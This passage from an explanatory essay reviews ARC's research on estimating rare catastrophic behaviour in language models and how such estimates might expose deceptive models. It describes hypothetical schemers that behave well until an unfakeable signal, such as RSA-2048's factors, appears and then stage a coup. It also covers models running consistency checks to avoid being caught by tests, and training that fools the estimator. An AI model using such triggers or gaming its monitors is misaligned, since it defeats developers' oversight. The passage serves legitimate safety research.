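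Their tests of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, show why such estimates are needed. The model's most predictable response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Wording also mattered a great deal. A harmless-looking paraphrase of one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, raised the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The smaller figure is less certain, because the researchers checked their method against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which can't confirm probabilities much below 10⁻⁴.

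*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the probability of rare properties in whole responses, such as unusually difficult prose from a small model trained on children's stories. Both projects study whole responses rather than the single tokens Wu and Hilton studied, but they still work by generating examples of the rare event. Steering makes that easier when researchers already have examples of the behaviour to steer towards. It may not help with a catastrophe nobody has thought of, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge fails to detect.

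### From matching sampling to beating it

ARC's own effort to outdo sampling rests on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that understanding a network's structure should never do worse than sampling its outputs. Roughly, for any network there should be an explanation of its structure, no longer than a fixed multiple of its parameter list, and an estimator that uses the explanation to meet three requirements for any chosen tolerance ε:

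- it takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve on average;
- it is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure and does not generalise from examples of its behaviour.

An explanation could meet the first two requirements by stating the answer, so ARC's full version also requires accurate answers to a large family of randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Neyman gives an example. Suppose an estimator's explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the estimator then tries a hundred inputs and gets a 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred inputs as 1s and keep its estimate for all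 the others at 0, because it has found no reason for the 1s. This appeals to ARC because a deceptive model's good behavior on tested inputs would not count as evidence about its behavior on other inputs.

Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough for rare catastrophes. Suppose the trigger probability is 10⁻¹² and the budget is a million samples. The variance of the output is then about 10⁻¹², so the matching sampling principle allows a squared error of 10⁻¹² / 10⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of (10⁻¹²)², or 10⁻²⁴, which is a million times smaller than the limit. Always answering zero stays within the limit whenever the probability is below one divided by the number of samples. An estimator could therefore satisfy the principle without providing any information about the events that ARC cares about. Neyman hopes that an estimator able to match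 sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured ones, including trained networks.

ARC's most developed result so far is about networks with no learned structure. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights and Gaussian inputs. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the language-model experiment.) Their method, cumulant propagation, extends the layer-by-layer recipe so that it can track not only averages and covariances but also higher-order quantities that measure how far the activations are from Gaussian.

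ARC's researchers proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method can reach a given small error with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

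ARC also tested rare events by making the network output 1 only when a final value exceeded 3. With computation equivalent to 5,695 samples, ordinary sampling becomes worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation kept its relative error under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million, and continued to beat the alternatives down to roughly two in a hundred million. At sufficiently low probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

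This is the best evidence so far that ARC's approach can estimate events too rare to sample, but it doesn't overturn the earlier ranking because Wu and colleagues did not compare the approach with importance sampling. The events also differ from deliberate catastrophes. In a random network, a value passes the threshold because many small contributions happen to add up, whereas a deceptive model would have learned when to misbehave. Xu warned in 2024 that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of how often it behaves catastrophically.

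In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees cover only random weights and training makes the weights less random. To handle trained networks, they suggest separating the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random remainder. They expect that finding the structured part will require access to the training process.

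The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, to improve its algorithms for random networks. ARC has made slower progress on learned structure. In ARC's 2026 post, Winer calls the random-network algorithm one of the "crown jewels" of the approach, but says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and using it in an estimator. Winer thinks finding good examples in simple settings would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

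## What a low estimate would show about a model

Suppose a developer has an adequate C and an estimator that works far below the rates sampling can reach. The developer still has to decide what a low estimate means. In the 2024 Alignment Research Center post, Xu argues that even a rough estimate could separate deceptive models from honest ones. The argument has four steps:

1. A deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity.
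2. When that happens, it acts catastrophically and triggers C, which raises its trigger probability.
3. An honest model almost never triggers C, because it could only do so by accident.
4. The two trigger probabilities are therefore so far apart that even a poor estimate can tell the models apart.

Suppose a deceptive model triggers C on one input in 10¹² and an honest model does so on one in 10³⁰. A developer who treats any estimate above 10⁻²⁰ as a warning could underestimate the deceptive model's rate by a factor of nearly 100 million and still flag the model. Xu adds that the estimator would only need to detect that M might deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions, without working out how often an honest model would cause one by accident.

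The claim about honest models is weaker for disasters that can happen without planning. Engineers used CFCs as refrigerants for decades before anyone knew they damaged the ozone layer, and an honest engineering assistant could make a similar mistake. If C detected the damage, the assistant's trigger probability would rise even though it had no harmful aims. The developer would still want to fix the mistake, so a high estimate would be useful even when it didn't indicate deception. A low estimate for a deceptive model would be much more dangerous.

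### A trigger that testers cannot produce

A deceptive model could avoid mistaking tests for real opportunities by waiting for a signal that nobody can fake. Matolcsi repeats an old example of Christiano's that uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Finding its two prime factors is extremely hard, but anyone who has them can check them with a single multiplication. The model behaves well until an input contains the correct factors, then stages a coup. If nobody could factor the number while the model was in training, the correct factors prove that training is over, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the input looks realistic.

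Testers still cannot produce the signal. The public record for factoring RSA numbers was 896 bits in September 2026, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. At the end of November, *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reported no public evidence that anyone had cracked RSA-2048.

Any D that testers could write and sample from would give the factors almost no weight. If D guessed 1,024-bit numbers at random, the chance of hitting one of the factors would be about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Even a perfect estimate of the danger on D would be astronomically small. Training on the logarithm of the estimate wouldn't help, because the estimate adds up every way M might trigger C. If other rare failures contributed 10⁻⁴⁰, removing the RSA-2048 trigger would change the total by about one part in 10²⁶⁸. Matolcsi expects that training would leave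 the plan intact.

### Choosing the input distribution

Xu suggests two ways to give realistic catastrophic inputs more weight. The first is to broaden the training distribution by adding noise. With enough noise, D becomes the uniform distribution over all possible inputs, which includes every catastrophic input. Most of those would be gibberish that M will never receive in use, though Xu thinks making M safer on random inputs might still make it somewhat safer in practice. The second is to use the red team's methods to generate the inputs in D, for example by having an AI system rewrite ordinary training inputs.

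Hilton's talk *Low Probability Estimation* illustrates this with a model that would behave differently once it believed the year was 2032. Testers could give it newspaper articles with altered dates, but an intelligent model would probably notice inconsistencies, such as an implausible president. They could instead randomise the president's name and every other detail they are unsure about. Suppose there are ten such details, each with 1,000 equally likely versions, only one of which the model would find convincing. A random set of articles would then fool the model with probability 10⁻³⁰. Testers would never see this happen in practice, but an estimator that found the ten checks inside the model could multiply the probabilities of passing each one. Training could then remove the behaviour that depends on those checks.

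An audience member asked Hilton why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be representative of the probability on a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that any form of adversarial training requires somebody to come up with plausible situations, but wasn't sure this was a very good answer. ARC's method helps with this step by letting testers leave blanks in a situation when they don't know how to fill them convincingly, though they still have to think of roughly the right situation.

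Matolcsi doubts that even this would be easy. It seems very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic, and harder still to predict that M might misbehave on it without being able to identify a single input that would cause the misbehaviour.

For cryptographic triggers, Hilton suggests defining D by a condition that its inputs must meet. Testers could then ask about "inputs that a certain hash function turns into a long string of zeros" without being able to produce one. The same method could work for RSA-2048. If D consists of inputs that contain the number's factors, the waiting model's trigger probability on D is close to 1, and the estimator has to estimate this without being given the factors. In the 2025 Alignment Research Center post, Neyman lists the need for such distributions among the technical issues that seem less difficult than fooling C or computing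 the probability efficiently. Earlier that year, Matolcsi wrote that he knew of no proposed solution.

A definition of this kind helps if testers, or the optimiser that adjusts D, can identify the condition. A deceptive model could choose any puzzle that it expects somebody to solve one day, not just a famous one like RSA-2048. Xu also imagines a model that uses obscure sociological principles to predict some feature of the future and waits for that feature to appear. Xu acknowledges that wider distributions and red-team distributions will miss some of these models. In such cases ARC hopes to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does, so that the estimate includes any information M has about a coming opportunity.

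### How large the errors could be

Even if D gives the trigger a reasonable weight, the estimate could be wrong by more than Xu's argument allows. An estimator that treats related events as independent can make errors of this size.

A forum commenter on Xu's post gave the example of a model waiting for the factors of RSA-2048. The model might run many consistency checks to make sure it isn't being fooled. If the factors are real, all the checks pass for that one reason. An estimator that misses this common cause will underestimate the risk by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of checks.

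Suppose a different model runs ten checks for the year 2032, and one input in a million is a flawless set of documents from that year. These inputs pass all ten checks and all other inputs fail them all, so the true trigger probability is 10⁻⁶. An estimator that treats the checks as independent would multiply the ten probabilities of 10⁻⁶ together and get 10⁻⁶⁰. That is far below the developer's warning level of 10⁻²⁰, so the deceptive model would look honest. The commenter expected such errors to be fairly common, because networks often combine many pieces of evidence that have a single cause. In Hilton's example, multiplying was correct because the testers randomised each detail separately.

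The commenter also described the opposite error. A model might invent fake instructions for making a bioweapon when a user is writing science fiction, but never give real ones. Suppose one request in a million leads it to write a scene with such instructions, and 90% of its technical writing is accurate. An estimator that treated these two probabilities as independent would calculate that the model gives working bioweapon instructions about once in 1.1 million requests, when the true rate is zero. To avoid the error, the estimator would have to account for how the model distinguishes fake instructions from real ones.

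The commenter worried that ARC's estimates would require something like understanding and have to meet a very high standard, yet would come from a fixed algorithm with no help from the flexible intelligence of people or language models. The commenter thought success was fairly unlikely but not impossible, since gradient descent is also a fixed algorithm and it produced the model's understanding. Someone replying from ARC's side agreed that it was "overall not that likely that everything pans out as hoped", but said ARC had other hopes if this path failed, such as learning some things from experiments and using an algorithm only for the last part of the estimate.

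### What the model or its training "knows"

Some correlations exist in the world but may not be reflected in the network. Matolcsi imagines a model that acts catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property appears in two. If the properties are independent, the chance that a prompt has all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the chance is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher.

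If the three properties overlapped completely, the sample would probably contain two prompts with all three, but it might not reveal a partial overlap. If one in 20 of the extremely unkind prompts also had the other two properties, the probability of all three would be 10⁻⁵, and a sample of 10,000 would contain no such prompt about 90% of the time. At one billion queries a day, that rate would produce 10,000 catastrophic responses daily, compared with one every four months if the properties were independent.

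According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that the estimate doesn't have to include everything that is true about the world. If M has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, that knowledge is somewhere in its parameters and the estimator should use it, but the estimator doesn't need to include facts that M hasn't learned. This standard makes sense for deliberate catastrophes, because a deceptive model can only plan around regularities it has learned. It is less helpful for accidents, since a correlation that M hasn't learned can still cause one. Matolcsi considers the position reasonable but doubts that it would help predict ordinary misbehaviour, such as the hostile outbursts of Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 chatbot, because a model usually hasn't learned how often prompts will provoke it.

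Xu applies a similar standard to the training process, using a computer science problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is made of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true", all of which must hold at once. If the variables take random values, a clause with three different variables holds with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives a 100-clause formula a probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can reliably get close to the true probability for every formula.

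Suppose M acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular formula. If somebody chose the formula at random, 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ is a sensible estimate, because it is the average over all such formulas. If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, the estimate could be far too low. For example, if 20 of the 100 clauses hold whenever x₁ is true, then half of all inputs satisfy those 20, and the estimate should rise to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Xu argues that training is computationally feasible and had the information needed to select the formula. ARC hopes to run a second process alongside training. This process would start by treating M as random, then update the estimate with the information training uses to shape M.

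Neyman thinks that building this explanation might cost about as much as training M, which would double the total cost. Winer's 2026 Alignment Research Center post explains why ARC wants to watch training and not just inspect the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does on particular inputs. If a network's parameters were scrambled like this, inspecting them afterwards would be hopeless. Winer proposes giving the estimator each fact when M learns it. If M learns that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, a plan to exploit this should raise the estimate even if no human knows the fact.

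Matolcsi finds the whole standard unclear. ARC often said the estimate had to reflect what stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, "knows". Matolcsi tried hard to understand the phrase during a year at ARC and still can't explain what it would mean, for example, for the probability that ChatGPT ends a 100-word response with a death threat. Winer's later account is more definite because it describes facts entering the estimator one by one, but nobody has yet shown how to recognise such a fact during training.

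The phrase has a clearer meaning when a deceptive model makes plans. Such a model may have its own estimate of how likely its signal is to appear, and a developer would want to know it. But getting the estimate out of a model that hides it is ARC's older problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Matolcsi also doubts that ARC's estimation methods would help. They follow a whole distribution of inputs through the network, while this estimate is inside the model on the one occasion when it plans.

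### A probability or a training signal

How much these problems matter depends on what the developer does with the estimate. For example, the developer might use it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. That would require the actual probability of catastrophe in use, so D would have to match real requests and the estimate would have to include the world's correlations. Winer suggests learning D from samples of real data and then using M's structure to work out how M behaves on it, but says that ARC has spent very little time on this. A safety case might also need an upper limit on the risk, but ARC aims for best guesses, which can be too low, because it doesn't expect guaranteed estimates to be feasible in general.

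The estimate can also be used as a training signal, with M trained to lower it. It doesn't have to be close to the true probability, as long as changes to M that lower it also make M safer. D doesn't have to resemble real requests either. Matolcsi considers this use promising and thinks that experiments with far simpler tools than ARC envisions could be fairly useful. Such tools might improve on adversarial training when triggers are too rare to find, or when a deceptive model has chosen them to be hard to find. A method could be worth using for this even if it missed the RSA-2048 trigger, though Matolcsi adds that a guarantee against the worst case would eventually require meaningful probabilities.

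Training against an estimate can also make the estimate less accurate. The model with ten checks for the year 2032 had an estimate of 10⁻⁶⁰ and a true rate of 10⁻⁶. An eleventh check that always agreed with the other ten would lower the estimate to 10⁻⁶⁶ without changing the model's behaviour. On a logarithmic scale, training would reward this as much as a real millionfold fall in risk. The model wouldn't need to intend this, because gradient descent favours any change that lowers the estimate.

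The optimiser that adjusts D would shift it towards distributions on which the estimate is too high, such as requests for thrillers about bioweapons. M might then lose the ability to write harmless fiction while its real dangers remained. The developer could check the estimates against samples if failures were common, but at the rates ARC cares about, sampling would not reveal the error. Winer's plan therefore calls for an "adversarially robust estimator", one that stays accurate when training optimises against it. In the 2024 forum discussion, the person replying from ARC's side had already acknowledged that it is hard to know whether best-guess estimates are at all reasonable, "especially when you train against them".
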